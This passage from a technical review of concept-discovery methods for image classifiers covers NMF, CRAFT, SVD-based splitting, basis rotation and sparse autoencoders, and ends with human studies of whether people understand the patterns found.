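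High fidelity does not show that people understand the patterns. In Zhang and colleagues' human study, participants were worst at recognising the patterns from PCA, the most faithful method. A good reconstruction of the activations does not guarantee high fidelity either. In an example from Fel, Boutin and colleagues, a "grass" pattern may help a lot to reconstruct the activations for a photograph of a St Bernard but hardly affect whether the network recognises the dog. NMF would still use one of its 10 patterns for the grass. *FACE* (2025) addresses this by adding a second aim to NMF, which is to keep the factorisation consistent with the network's predictions.

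### CRAFT

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, also use NMF, but on crops of images instead of single positions. Their method has these steps:

1. Take the images that the network assigns to a category, whatever their true label. This keeps the network's mistakes in the data.
2. Cut random rectangular crops from them and resize each one to the network's input size.
3. Pass every crop through the network and average its activations over all positions, so that each crop gives one row of the table.
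4. Factorise the table with NMF into 25 patterns.
5. Score the importance of each pattern.
6. Show people the crops with the highest scores on each pattern, and draw maps of where the pattern occurs in a given image.
7. If a pattern makes no sense, take the crops that score highest on it and factorise their activations at an earlier layer.

Crops avoid the grey padding that ACE puts around its segments. They also resemble the network's training images, because modern training routines crop images at random. But a rectangular crop usually contains more than one thing, and the factorisation has to separate them.

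Fel, Picard and colleagues object that ICE treats grass at the top and bottom of an image as different concepts. This objection seems to conflict with ICE's table, in which one direction can represent grass anywhere in the image.

**Importance.** CRAFT multiplies the scores of each pattern by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the network and records how much the category score Y varies. The total Sobol index of pattern i is

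E[Var(Y | every multiplier except the i-th)] / Var(Y).

The numerator is the average variance that remains when only pattern i's multiplier changes. It includes the pattern's joint effects with other patterns, which can matter if the remaining layers are non-linear.

Everything after the last layer is linear, which simplifies the index. If the patterns contribute c₁, c₂ and so on to an image's score, the index of pattern i is cᵢ² divided by the sum of all the squares. For example, contributions of 3, 2 and −1 give indices of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. Squaring removes the sign, so a pattern that lowers the score by 3 ranks as high as one that raises it by 3, and users need to check the sign separately.

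In a test on more than 100,000 images, the category score fell faster when Fel, Picard and colleagues removed patterns in order of their Sobol indices than when they followed the order given by TCAV, the measure ACE uses. Fel, Boutin and colleagues later proved that at the last layer, several simpler measures give the best possible order for this test. One of them multiplies a pattern's score by the gradient, and at that layer the product equals the pattern's contribution. The Sobol index is therefore mainly useful at earlier layers.

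**Concept attribution maps.** In ICE, each column of S already gives a 7 by 7 map for every image. CRAFT averages over positions, so it needs another way to locate a pattern in the image. Ordinary heatmap methods use derivatives to trace a category's score back to the pixels. A pattern's score is harder to trace because it comes from solving a minimisation problem and has no explicit formula to differentiate. But the solution satisfies certain equations, and implicit differentiation calculates how the scores must change to keep those equations true when the activations change slightly. Combining this with the network's derivatives links the score to each pixel, so standard heatmap methods can be used for patterns as well as categories.

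Fel, Picard and colleagues illustrate what CRAFT adds with a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a ResNet-50 classified as "shovel". An ordinary heatmap shows which regions mattered but doesn't explain the error. CRAFT's maps show two patterns, which the researchers interpreted as "dirt" and "ski pants". Both are common in pictures of people with shovels; people wear ski pants to clear snow, for example. This explanation of the mistake is plausible, but it depends on the researchers having named the patterns correctly.

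Late layers tend to merge different concepts that belong to one category, so a pattern found there can be a blend. To split a puzzling pattern into sub-patterns, CRAFT selects the 10% of crops that score highest on it, takes their activations from an earlier layer and runs NMF again. In the researchers' human study, participants usually judged that a crop fitted the sub-pattern better than the original pattern. If a pattern blends two concepts and one produces much stronger activations, the top 10% may contain only that one, and this step would then miss the other.

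### Splitting directions that mix several things

In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) start with directions that reconstruct the activations well and correct them afterwards. They average each image's activations over positions, then apply singular value decomposition (SVD) to the whole dataset at once rather than one category at a time. SVD is PCA without subtracting the average. The first SVD direction for the mouth-and-eyes table is (1, 1), roughly "face", and the second is (1, −1).

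SVD sorts its directions by how much of the activations they account for, and the network may not use the top ones. Graziani and colleagues therefore rank them again for each category. For every image, they multiply its coefficient along a direction by the gradient of the category's score along the same direction. A strong activation with almost no gradient then counts for little, and so does a steep gradient where there is almost no activation. They average the products over the category's images and compare the result with other images:

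z = (category average − average for other categories) / standard deviation for other categories.

The directions with the highest z can still mix unrelated things. In Inception-V3, the top direction for "police van" responded to tyres, police lettering and the chests of dogs. To separate such mixtures, Graziani and colleagues collect the images with the highest coefficients on a direction and use hierarchical clustering to estimate how many groups the images form. They then run k-means with that number, drop groups of fewer than about five images and take the centre of each remaining group as a concept vector. The police van direction split into one vector for the lettering and one for dog fur. Another direction split into vectors for babies, teddy bears and necklaces.

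The new vectors are no longer perpendicular, which seems a small loss. In the layer examined, most SVD directions formed a single group and needed no splitting, while many individual channels formed two or more. But these results depend on the distance threshold used to separate groups, and a stricter threshold would reveal more mixtures.

Graziani and colleagues tested how much the patterns matter by removing them in two ways, with different results. When they hid the image regions where the first five patterns were strongest, the network's accuracy fell by at least 80% for 962 of the 1,000 categories. But each pattern's mask covers the top fifth of its map, so five masks that did not overlap would hide the entire image. In the second, more informative test, they zeroed the weights of the channels most involved in the five patterns. Accuracy on validation images fell from 76.2% to 67.6%,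 compared with 73.4% when they zeroed random weights. The patterns clearly matter more than random weights do, but the network kept most of its accuracy without them.

### Searching for a rotation

If P has as many perpendicular directions as the layer has channels, any rotation of them reconstructs every activation exactly, so the search needs a criterion other than reconstruction error to choose between rotations.

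In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) look for an interpretable basis by starting from how labelled concepts apply to images. Only a few concepts apply to any one patch. A patch of a red car, for example, is a car and is red, but it is not a plane, the sky, white or most other things. A good set of concept detectors should therefore have only a few that respond to each patch, and the researchers search for the rotation of the activation space that comes closest to this.

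Each direction wᵢ acts as a detector with a threshold b. Its output for a patch x is a number between 0 and 1,

yᵢ = σ((wᵢ·x − b)/M),

where σ is an S-shaped function and M sets how gradually the output rises from 0 to 1. The search adjusts the directions, the threshold and M to reduce a weighted sum of four penalties:

- **Sparsity** is the entropy of the outputs after dividing them by their sum. It is low when a few detectors account for most of the response.
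- **Maximum activation** makes the strongest detector give a confident yes.
- **Inactive classifier** penalises detectors that respond to hardly any patches.
- **Maximum margin** favours a wide gap between yes and no.

The first penalty, entropy, depends only on the proportions of the detectors' outputs, so a second is needed to penalise weak outputs. Outputs of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) have an entropy of 0.57, compared with 1.58 for three equal outputs. Outputs of (0.09, 0.005, 0.005) also have an entropy of 0.57, even though no detector responds strongly. The second penalty, on maximum activation, is 0.57 for the first set and 3.89 for the weak one. The third penalty discourages solutions in which one detector responds to everything and the rest to nothing. Without it, the directions were worse than single channels on one of the two scores described below.

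Doumanoglou and colleagues defend perpendicular directions by arguing that independent concepts should not affect each other's scores. If "car" and "red" were less than 90° apart, cars would score as slightly red. They accept that this fails for concepts that go together, such as a car and its wheels. As further support, they measured the angles between 660 directions trained on labelled objects and parts, and found averages of 86° and 88° in two networks. This is weak evidence because random directions in 512 dimensions are also about 90° apart, give or take 2.5°, and the closest pair of labelled directions was only 45.5° apart.

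To test the result, they named each direction after the Broden concept it overlapped best and scored the overlap from 0 to 1. The first total score adds up the overlaps of all the directions. The second counts each concept only once, at its best overlap. The directions scored clearly higher than single channels on the first total, but only in some networks on the second. Compared with directions trained on labels, the directions found by factorising scored higher on the first total and much lower on the second, because many of them matched the same concepts. In one network, even single channels scored higher than the directions trained on labels on the first total, which suggests that it gives too much credit for repeated concepts.

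A sparse rotation may have little to do with what the network predicts. Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens (2024) added a fifth penalty in a follow-up, *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers*. For each patch, the algorithm finds the detectors that respond and moves the activations back until those detectors no longer respond. The penalty is low if the network can then no longer classify the image. They argue that linking detectors to predictions in this way could also reveal a concept that the network uses but people do not know, though they left that for future work.

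The second score rose from 28.4 to 31.5 for a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, and from 18.5 to 26.9 for a ResNet-50 trained on actions in video. For a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet it barely changed, from 11.7 to 12.1, and single channels already scored 11.9. The matches were also loose: ResNet-18 has 512 directions in this layer, so its best first score of 69.4 is an average overlap of 0.14, up from 0.07 for single channels. Some of these directions may correspond to things that people would recognise but Broden doesn't list. This second version also relied on labels indirectly, because the researchers used them to tune the penalty weights. The best weight for the new penalty was 0.25 for one network and 0.05 for another, so someone without labels can treat the published values only as a starting point.

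### Choosing the layer

The last convolutional layer is the best place to begin, because each pattern there has one fixed importance for a category. At earlier layers the importance changes from image to image, so Zhang and colleagues have to average it. When Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared four stages of ResNet-50, the quality of the factorisation and the accuracy of the importance scores both tended to be highest at the last stage.

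If the last layer's patterns look mixed or too coarse, going back to earlier layers only for those patterns, as CRAFT does, takes less work than factorising every layer. In practice, people also choose layers by eye. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, used late layers in five networks and say they picked them by a subjective look at the patterns. This is reasonable for exploration, but it favours layers whose patterns people find easy to name, which is a drawback if the aim is to learn whether the network also uses patterns that are hard to name.

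NMF also needs a layer with no negative activations. Layers that end by replacing negative values with zero meet this condition, but some newer networks have layers that do not. Mikriukov and colleagues set negative values to zero before running NMF. This discards any information those values carry, and a fidelity test that compares the result with the network's original predictions should detect the loss.

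### Choosing the number of patterns

The number of patterns varies widely between papers. Zhang and colleagues used 10 per category in their human study and showed participants the five most important. CRAFT uses 25. Graziani and colleagues keep between one and five directions per category, while Doumanoglou and colleagues use as many directions as there are channels for all categories together.

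Choosing the number of patterns by fidelity is more principled, and ICE makes this easy. One sets a target, such as agreement with the network on 90% of held-out images, and adds patterns until the factorisation reaches it. The held-out images matter because adding patterns never worsens the fit to the training table. If fidelity levels off early, further patterns give people more to inspect with little gain in fidelity. At 25 patterns per category, ImageNet's 1,000 categories produce 25,000 patterns to inspect.

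With PCA, going from 10 patterns to 11 leaves the first 10 unchanged. NMF has to be refitted, which can change all of them. Any names that people gave to the first 10 may then no longer apply, so it is better to choose the number before asking anyone to look at the patterns. If a pattern still appears when the number changes from, say, 10 to 15 to 20, that is some evidence that it reflects the activations and not the chosen number.

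Meeting a fidelity target does not ensure that a factorisation captures rare patterns. Suppose the photographer's watermark that ACE would probably drop appears in 10 of the 100 images and covers two positions in each. It then accounts for 20 of the 4,900 rows, and a factorisation into 10 patterns can leave it out with almost no increase in squared error. Even if the network gets all 10 of those images right only because of the watermark, losing it would lower the agreement by at most 10 percentage points, so a target of 90% could still be met. Sorting the images by how badly the factorisation rebuilds their activations and predictions, then checking what the worst ones have in common, may reveal such patterns.

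## Finding concepts with sparse autoencoders

NMF and related methods usually describe one category at a time, with perhaps 10 or 25 patterns, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually describes a whole layer for all categories at once, with thousands of patterns. An SAE often has several times as many patterns as the layer has channels, but uses only a few of them for any one patch. This makes sense if the layer represents more things than it has channels, which researchers call superposition.

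### More features than channels

In this literature, a feature is any property of the input that a network represents, whether or not people can name it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to store five features in two channels, and varied how often the features occurred. When the features were usually present, the networks stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and lost the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four features in two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, they stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon.

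Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature at strength 1 causes a false reading of cos 72°, or 0.31, on each of its neighbours. The network can remove this by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero. But if the features on either side of a third one occur together, their sum points exactly along the third direction with a length of 0.62, so the two channels hold the same values as if the third feature had occurred alone at strength 0.62. Superposition therefore works well only when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together.

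The number of almost perpendicular directions in a layer grows exponentially with its number of channels, so the 2,048 channels of ResNet-50's last layer could in principle represent far more than 2,048 rare features.

Superposition makes single channels polysemantic. If the first channel of the toy network lies along one of the five directions, it also has a weight of 0.31 for each of the two neighbouring directions, so it responds to three unrelated features. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from ResNet-50, where unit 1929, near the end of the network, responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars.

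A polysemantic channel doesn't prove superposition, though. A network with two channels and only two features could store them along (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the second channel would respond to both. Elhage and colleagues expect such arrangements to be less common in convolutional networks, because the activation function acts on each channel separately, which encourages features to line up with channels.

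Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real network, because that would require a list of its true features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) looked for indirect evidence by comparing ordinary ResNet-18 networks with ones trained to resist adversarial examples (images with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes). At the same sparsity, SAEs reconstructed the resistant networks' activations more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. That is plausible, but activations that vary along fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, with or without superposition.

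### Encoder, decoder and loss

For an activation vector x, a common form of SAE computes

s = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + c.

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a constant vector c from x, multiplies the result by a table of weights E, adds a constant for each pattern and replaces negative values with zero (the ReLU step), which gives one score per pattern. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each pattern's direction p by its score and adds the results. For ResNet-50's last layer and 16,384 patterns, x contains 2,048 numbers and s contains 16,384 scores, nearly all of them zero.

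Training adjusts all of these weights to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(s₁ + s₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, as in NMF. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the size of each score. The directions usually have length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the scores and lengthening the directions.

As in NMF, the scores cannot be negative, but the directions can contain negative numbers. The encoder calculates a new patch's scores in one step, whereas NMF requires solving a minimisation problem.

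Suppose that a layer has two channels and three features: fur along (1, 0), wheels along (0, 1) and lettering along (0.6, 0.8). A patch with lettering at strength 2 has the activation (1.2, 1.6). NMF with two patterns can rebuild every patch exactly from fur and wheels, so it reports this one as a mixture of 1.2 fur and 1.6 wheel. An SAE with all three directions can describe the patch in the same way, with scores that add up to 2.8, or as lettering alone, with a score of 2. Both have no error, and the L1 penalty favours lettering. (If the patch really does show a furry wheel, the SAE gets it wrong.)

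The encoder still has to find this answer. If its weights equal the directions and it has no constants, the scores are 1.2 for fur, 1.6 for wheels and 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2 for lettering. Using all three would reconstruct the activation as (2.4, 3.2), twice its actual value. Training can correct this by changing the weights. For example, with fur weights of (1, −0.75), the fur score becomes 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 for this patch but stays at 1 for a patch of fur.

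### L1, TopK and matching pursuit

The L1 penalty also makes the remaining scores too small. With lettering alone, the loss is (2 − s)² + λs, which is lowest at s = 2 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the score is 1.9 instead of 2.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest scores, sets the others to zero and trains on the reconstruction error alone, without an L1 penalty. In the example, k = 1 leaves lettering at 2, the correct value. With k = 2, the untrained encoder also keeps the wheel score of 1.6 and rebuilds the patch as (1.2, 3.2). The user controls the number of patterns directly, but that number is the same for every patch, whether it shows blank sky or a crowded street.

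Matching pursuit chooses patterns one at a time. It finds the best match, subtracts it from the activation, and repeats the search on what is left. Here it picks lettering at 2, which leaves nothing for a second step to add. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds this into an SAE that uses at most T patterns after T steps, designed for concepts that form levels, such as "dog" and a breed of dog. According to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), this SAE's error keeps falling as it takes more steps, whereas the error of ReLU-based SAEs levels off when they are allowed more patterns than they used in training. The steps have to run in order, so they take longer than a single pass.

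SAEs can also waste much of their capacity on dead patterns, which never activate. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains one cause. If all activations share a large common component, the patterns that point along it always have the highest activations. In the extreme case, a TopK SAE with 8,192 patterns and k = 64 uses the same 64 for every input, and the other 99.2% are dead. Subtracting the average activation before training avoids this. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) adds a term to the loss that trains dead patterns to rebuild what the active ones miss, and reports that almost none remain dead in its language models.

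### The missing curve detectors

The best-known use of SAEs on a convolutional network is on InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Earlier researchers had studied it channel by channel and found a family of curve detectors in the layer "mixed3b". Each of these channels responds to curves at one orientation, but some orientations had no matching channel.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained L1 SAEs on this layer and four earlier ones. She took activation vectors from 10 positions in each ImageNet training image, favouring positions with large activations because most positions show background and produce small ones. Training went through about 5 billion vectors. She then showed the network artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some SAE patterns matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations that those detectors did not cover.

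Testing with artificial curves gives stronger evidence than a set of similar-looking photographs, because the curves vary one property at a time and show exactly when the pattern responds. The result also fits superposition well, since the network responds to more orientations than it has curve channels.

Gorton also examined a channel that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it into a left curve, a right curve and a pattern that still responded to both. She suspected that this last pattern was a failure of the SAE, so she trained two more SAEs with higher L1 penalties. In these, the double pattern was weaker and the single curves were stronger. This supports her suspicion, but it also means that the penalty partly determines which patterns people see.

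Another channel, which responds to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one for fur. Gorton presents all of these as examples in a very early report and doesn't try to show how typical they are. Her SAEs for the last two layers each covered only one branch, a group of filters of the same size. When she later trained on all of "mixed3b", no pattern lay entirely within the branch she had used, and the most concentrated had about 80% of its weight there. The curve detectors are real patterns, but the first SAE covered only part of each.

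### Later work on convolutional networks

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) applies TopK SAEs to five later layers, covering all branches. The patterns it finds include animals facing left or right, animal body parts, colours and particular kinds of dog. Few people would think to look for "animal facing left", or for the basketball jerseys that ACE found. Like Gorton's study, the paper gives examples and not a full count.

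*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* reports less favorable results. It trains an L1 SAE with 8,192 patterns on the last stage of ConvNeXt-Tiny and examines eight patterns chosen because people could interpret them. These include patterns for landing gear, cockpits and cabin windows, but none of the eight matches a single concept perfectly. For instance, a landing gear pattern also responds to areas around the engine.

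Suppressing any one of the eight patterns across the whole image never changed the network's prediction. Blurring the 3 by 3 block of positions around the pattern's strongest response changed 22% of predictions, compared with 4.5% for a random block. This suggests that the patterns point to parts of the image that matter. But a block of nine positions covers almost a fifth of the image and affects many patterns at once, so the blurring doesn't show that the network relies on the named pattern.

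If superposition hides features that different networks share, SAEs should make the networks look more alike. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) tested this in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, using two ResNet-50 networks trained from different random starting points. SAE patterns from the two networks matched better than channels did in a late layer but worse in a middle layer, perhaps because the middle layer's features are simpler and the SAE's own errors outweigh any benefit. This is a reason to start with late layers, though Gorton's curves show that earlier ones can be worthwhile.

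### What carries over from vision transformers

Many recent SAE results for images come from vision transformers, not convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and gives each patch a vector, which later layers update using information from all the other patches. The matching pursuit results above come from DINOv2, a vision transformer.

The same mathematics works for convolutional networks, because an SAE takes a list of numbers and doesn't depend on what produced it. *DUNE* (2026), which splits polysemantic units into their separate concepts, treats a position in a convolutional feature map and a patch vector in a transformer as the same kind of data point.

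SAEs may improve on single channels by less in convolutional networks than in transformers. No activation function favours single channels in the main vectors that pass between a transformer's layers, so there is little reason to expect those channels to be understandable. Convolutional networks do have activation functions that favour single channels, which makes their channels a stronger baseline. The difference between architectures in Longon and colleagues' results also suggests this, as SAE patterns matched better than single units in both of the vision transformer layers they tested.

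*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that the patches that activate a pattern most strongly explain it only if the pattern depends on what is in those patches. In a transformer, it may depend on something on the other side of the image. Early layers of a convolutional network limit how far away the cause can be, because each position reflects only a small area of the image, but late layers limit this much less.

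### Why a sparse direction may still mean nothing to people

SAEs depend on the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues divide into two claims: activations break down into features that make sense independently of one another, and each feature corresponds to a direction. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) list three conditions that SAE designers use to apply the hypothesis: there are many more patterns than channels, the patterns' directions are nearly perpendicular, and each activation uses only a few patterns. They argue that these conditions may be necessary for finding human concepts but are not sufficient.

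The conditions are weaker than they look. The user chooses the number of patterns and, in a TopK SAE, how many are active. In a large layer, even random directions are nearly perpendicular to each other. None of the conditions requires the patterns to be understandable to people.

Sparsity can make the patterns harder to understand. Suppose that a network represents wheels along (1, 0) and mud along (0, 1), and that muddy wheels are common. A muddy wheel then has the activation (1, 1). Describing it as a wheel plus mud gives an L1 penalty of 2, while describing it with a single pattern along (0.71, 0.71) gives 1.41. If the SAE has a spare pattern, it will therefore tend to use it for muddy wheels, even though the network represents wheels and mud separately. People can still name a muddy wheel, but they might not recognize anything in a pattern that combined a faint blur with a particular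 shade of grey.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues add that a direction doesn't specify a concept by itself. People interpret a pattern from the images that activate it, and these depend on the threshold as well as the direction. In a TopK SAE, they also depend on how strongly other patterns activate, because only the strongest are kept. On this view, a pattern is polysemantic only relative to human vocabulary, since the images that activate it might form a single concept for the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise allows for concepts that are coherent and reusable within a network but have no natural description.

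### Dictionary size and sparsity

The SAEs trained on InceptionV1 have 2 to 16 times as many patterns as the channels they cover. For ResNet-50's last layer, a factor of 8 gives 16,384 patterns and about 67 million weights, more than ResNet-50 has. An SAE with more patterns can separate rarer features, but it also tends to split common ones into near-duplicates.

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) tested dictionary sizes from 512 to about 32,000 patterns. It measured how closely the best pattern for each category lined up with the network's weights for that category, where 1 is perfect. For a standard TopK SAE on ConvNeXt, the score stayed at about 0.17 at every size. On ResNet-50 it rose from 0.23 to 0.33 at 8,000 patterns and then stopped improving. This test is limited because a category such as "police van" may consist of several good patterns, none of which matches it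 alone. Still, the results give little reason to start with the largest dictionary that fits in memory.

The sparsity setting k is commonly between 8 and 64, and Bozoukov used 32. If k is too low, the SAE merges things that occur together, like the mud and the wheel, and if it is too high, the patterns can become mixtures again. A sensible approach is to try several values and choose the smallest k with acceptable fidelity, measured as in ICE.

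Published values of λ are much harder to reuse. The aircraft study uses 0.01 and Gorton uses about 0.0000035, but the aircraft study averages both terms of the loss. If those terms were summed over all channels and patterns instead, the equivalent λ would be 0.01 × 768/8,192, or about 0.0009. The effect of λ also depends on how large the activations are. It is safer to adjust λ until the average number of active patterns per patch looks right.

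### Whole images or patches

An SAE can use the vector at each position or one vector for the whole image. *SALVE* (2025) takes the second approach with ResNet-18 and trains on activations averaged over all positions. Averaging leaves less data to process, but it mixes together all parts of the image and discards where each part was.

Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, train sparse autoencoders on a vision transformer, with 8,192 patterns for patches and 2,048 for whole images. The patch patterns tend to capture parts, and the image patterns tend to capture whole scenes or objects. Benou and Riklin Raviv also warn that if one names a patch pattern by looking at whole images, a pattern for licence plates may get the label "car".

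Patches are the better default for a convolutional network. Because the decoder is linear, decoding a patch SAE's average scores over an image also gives a reconstruction of the averaged activations. The user gets both where each concept appears and a description of what reaches the final layer.

### Reviewing thousands of patterns

Inspecting 8,192 patterns at one minute each would take 137 hours, so people have to choose which ones to inspect. The aircraft study ranks patterns by their average activation on the 50 patches that activate each one most, and inspects the top 100, about 1% of the total. This favours patterns that activate strongly, which may not be the ones that affect predictions. SALVE ranks patterns by their average activation within each category. At a network's last layer, researchers can also rank patterns by their contributions to the category score, calculated as in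 ICE.

Looking beyond the strongest examples again helps with the patterns on the list. Gorton divides the range from zero to the maximum activation into ten equal intervals and shows random examples from each.

Grouping similar patterns can also save reviewers time. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) trains a variant of the SAE on 32 rotated and mirrored versions of each image. The variant links patterns that differ only by rotation or mirroring, so a reviewer can inspect the curve detectors as one family.

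Someone who already has a concept in mind can look for the patterns that detect it, though this reintroduces human labels. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) uses SAM 3 to mark where a named object appears, ranks patterns by how much more they activate there than on other objects, and finds the smallest set that detects the object nearly as well as all the patterns together. Baker tested this on transformer blocks inside an image generator, but the steps need only activations and masks, so they should also work on a convolutional feature map.

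### When to use an SAE instead of NMF

An SAE is the better choice for surveying a whole layer across many categories. It trains on small batches, so the full table of activations never has to fit in memory. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images give about 63 million vectors on a 7 by 7 grid. An SAE also accepts negative activations, which networks such as ConvNeXt produce.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually reconstructs activations better as well. Fel, Lubana and colleagues compared 2,000-pattern dictionaries on DINOv2 and found that a TopK SAE explained about 90% of the variation, against 67% for semi-NMF, a variant of NMF that allows negative activations.

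Better reconstruction did not mean better separation of objects. In another of their tests, they made collages of four objects and measured how accurately the best single pattern for each object indicated whether it was present. On ResNet-50, the TopK SAE scored 82% and semi-NMF 83%, barely better than the 80% that always answering "absent" would score with a set of 20 objects. Their archetypal SAE, which builds each direction as a weighted average of real activations, scored 96%. Each method could use only as many patterns as there were objects, so standard SAEs could not benefit from a large dictionary.

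NMF is a more sensible choice than an SAE for one category and a few hundred images. With only a hundred images, an SAE with 16,384 patterns could assign a separate one to each patch. NMF also gives people far fewer patterns to inspect, and its results vary less from run to run.

An SAE may never learn a rare pattern such as the photographer's watermark, even though it has room for it and a small factorisation would leave it out. Suppose the watermark appears in a tenth of one category's 1,300 training images and covers two positions in each. It would then be in 260 of the SAE's 63 million training vectors, or about four in a million, compared with 20 in 4,900 in an NMF run on that category alone. Training only on the strongest positions, as Bozoukov does, could remove even those 260. If one category may have a problem of this kind, it makes sense to also run NMF on that category.

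## Testing whether people understand the patterns found

The person who runs a discovery method usually decides what each pattern shows by looking at its prototype images. That person knows the network, has seen many such images and hopes the method works, so other people may not see the same thing. Researchers have five main ways to test this, and a pattern can do well on one and badly on another.

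| Test | What participants do | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder | Pick out the image that does not belong | The pattern's images look alike |
| Matching | See a highlighted region and choose its pattern from several | People can tell the pattern from others |
| Free naming | Describe the pattern in a word or two | People can put what they see into words |
| Name agreement | Nothing further: researchers compare the names | Different people see the same thing |
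| Output prediction | Guess the network's answer for a new image | The patterns help people understand the network |

### Intruders and one-word names

Ghorbani and colleagues gave 30 people an intruder test of the patterns found by ACE, a method that clusters pieces of images. Each question showed six images, one of which did not belong with the rest. Fifteen questions used ACE's patterns and fifteen used concepts that people had labelled in the Broden collection. Participants were right 99% of the time for ACE's patterns and 97% for the labelled concepts, compared with the one time in six expected from guessing.

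The two scores differ by about a third of a question per person, and both are so close to the maximum that the test could hardly distinguish good patterns from very good ones. The result therefore doesn't show that ACE's patterns are more coherent than labelled concepts.

The participants also saw four segments from one pattern next to four random segments from the same category, and chose the more meaningful set. They picked the pattern 95.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They then described their choice in one word. On average, about 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words covered 77% of the answers. For one pattern, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Those answers are close in meaning, but an engineer would want to know which is right, because a network that responds to faces will behave differently from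 one that responds to whole people.

The 56% figure is hard to judge as high or low because nobody named the labelled concepts for comparison. People shown a set of labelled wheels might also have split between "wheel", "tyre" and "bike". Ghorbani and colleagues do not say how they chose the patterns for the questions. They report that the incoherent patterns were never among a category's five most important, so a questionnaire built from the most important patterns would have left out the incoherent ones.

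In the CRAFT study, Fel and colleagues ran a harder intruder test. Each question showed five crops, and the intruder came from a different pattern in the same category. This made it harder to spot, because two parts of one parachute have more in common than a parachute and a wheel. The 36 machine-learning experts found the intruder 70% of the time and the 37 laypeople found it 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. An intruder score therefore means little unless the reader knows where the intruders came from.

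### Matching regions to patterns

Zhang and colleagues recruited 157 people online to compare the three factorisation methods in ICE. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups of about 17 people, one for each combination of the three methods and three settings. Each question showed an image with one region highlighted, next to five patterns from the same category with five prototype images each. Participants chose the pattern that the region belonged to and described each pattern in a word or two. They did this for 15 images after five practice ones, and also rated their confidence.

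| Network and images | Method | Matching accuracy | Name similarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | NMF | 74.4% | 0.59 | 77.7% |
| | Clusters | 66.3% | 0.56 | 75.6% |
| | PCA | 37.8% | 0.52 | 78.3% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | NMF | 62.6% | 0.57 | 69.3% |
| | Clusters | 44.8% | 0.53 | 75.1% |
| | PCA | 40.0% | 0.49 | 76.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | NMF | 81.1% | 0.70 | 79.5% |
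| | Clusters | 78.6% | 0.70 | 75.0% |
| | PCA | 57.0% | 0.59 | 61.1% |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three settings (p < 0.001 each time). The evidence that it beats clustering is much weaker, because the difference was statistically significant only for Inception-V3 (p = 0.019). The eight-point gap on ResNet-50 and ImageNet could be chance (p = 0.16), and on the birds there was almost no gap.

The confidence ratings are the most useful part of this study for a practitioner. On ResNet-50 and ImageNet, people who saw PCA's patterns were wrong more than 60% of the time but felt just as confident as people who saw NMF's. On Inception-V3, the most accurate group was the least confident, although that difference could be due to chance. Confidence did follow accuracy on the bird data, where it was 18 points lower for PCA than for NMF (p = 0.002). So people sometimes notice that they do not understand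 a pattern, but not reliably, and asking colleagues whether a pattern makes sense to them can't replace a test with right and wrong answers.

The accuracy figures describe each pattern at its clearest. Zhang and colleagues took every test image from the 10% that activated the target pattern most strongly. This avoided asking participants about a tail in a photograph that shows only the front half of a dog, but it leaves open whether people would recognise the pattern when it is only moderately active, as it is in most of the cases where the network uses it.

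Grobrügge and colleagues used a similar test to compare their method, HU-MCD, with ACE and MCD on ResNet-50. Each of the 41 participants answered five matching questions for each method. The five candidates were drawn at random from a category's ten most important patterns. Participants also named the candidates they could recognise.

| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching accuracy | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
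| Patterns rated recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
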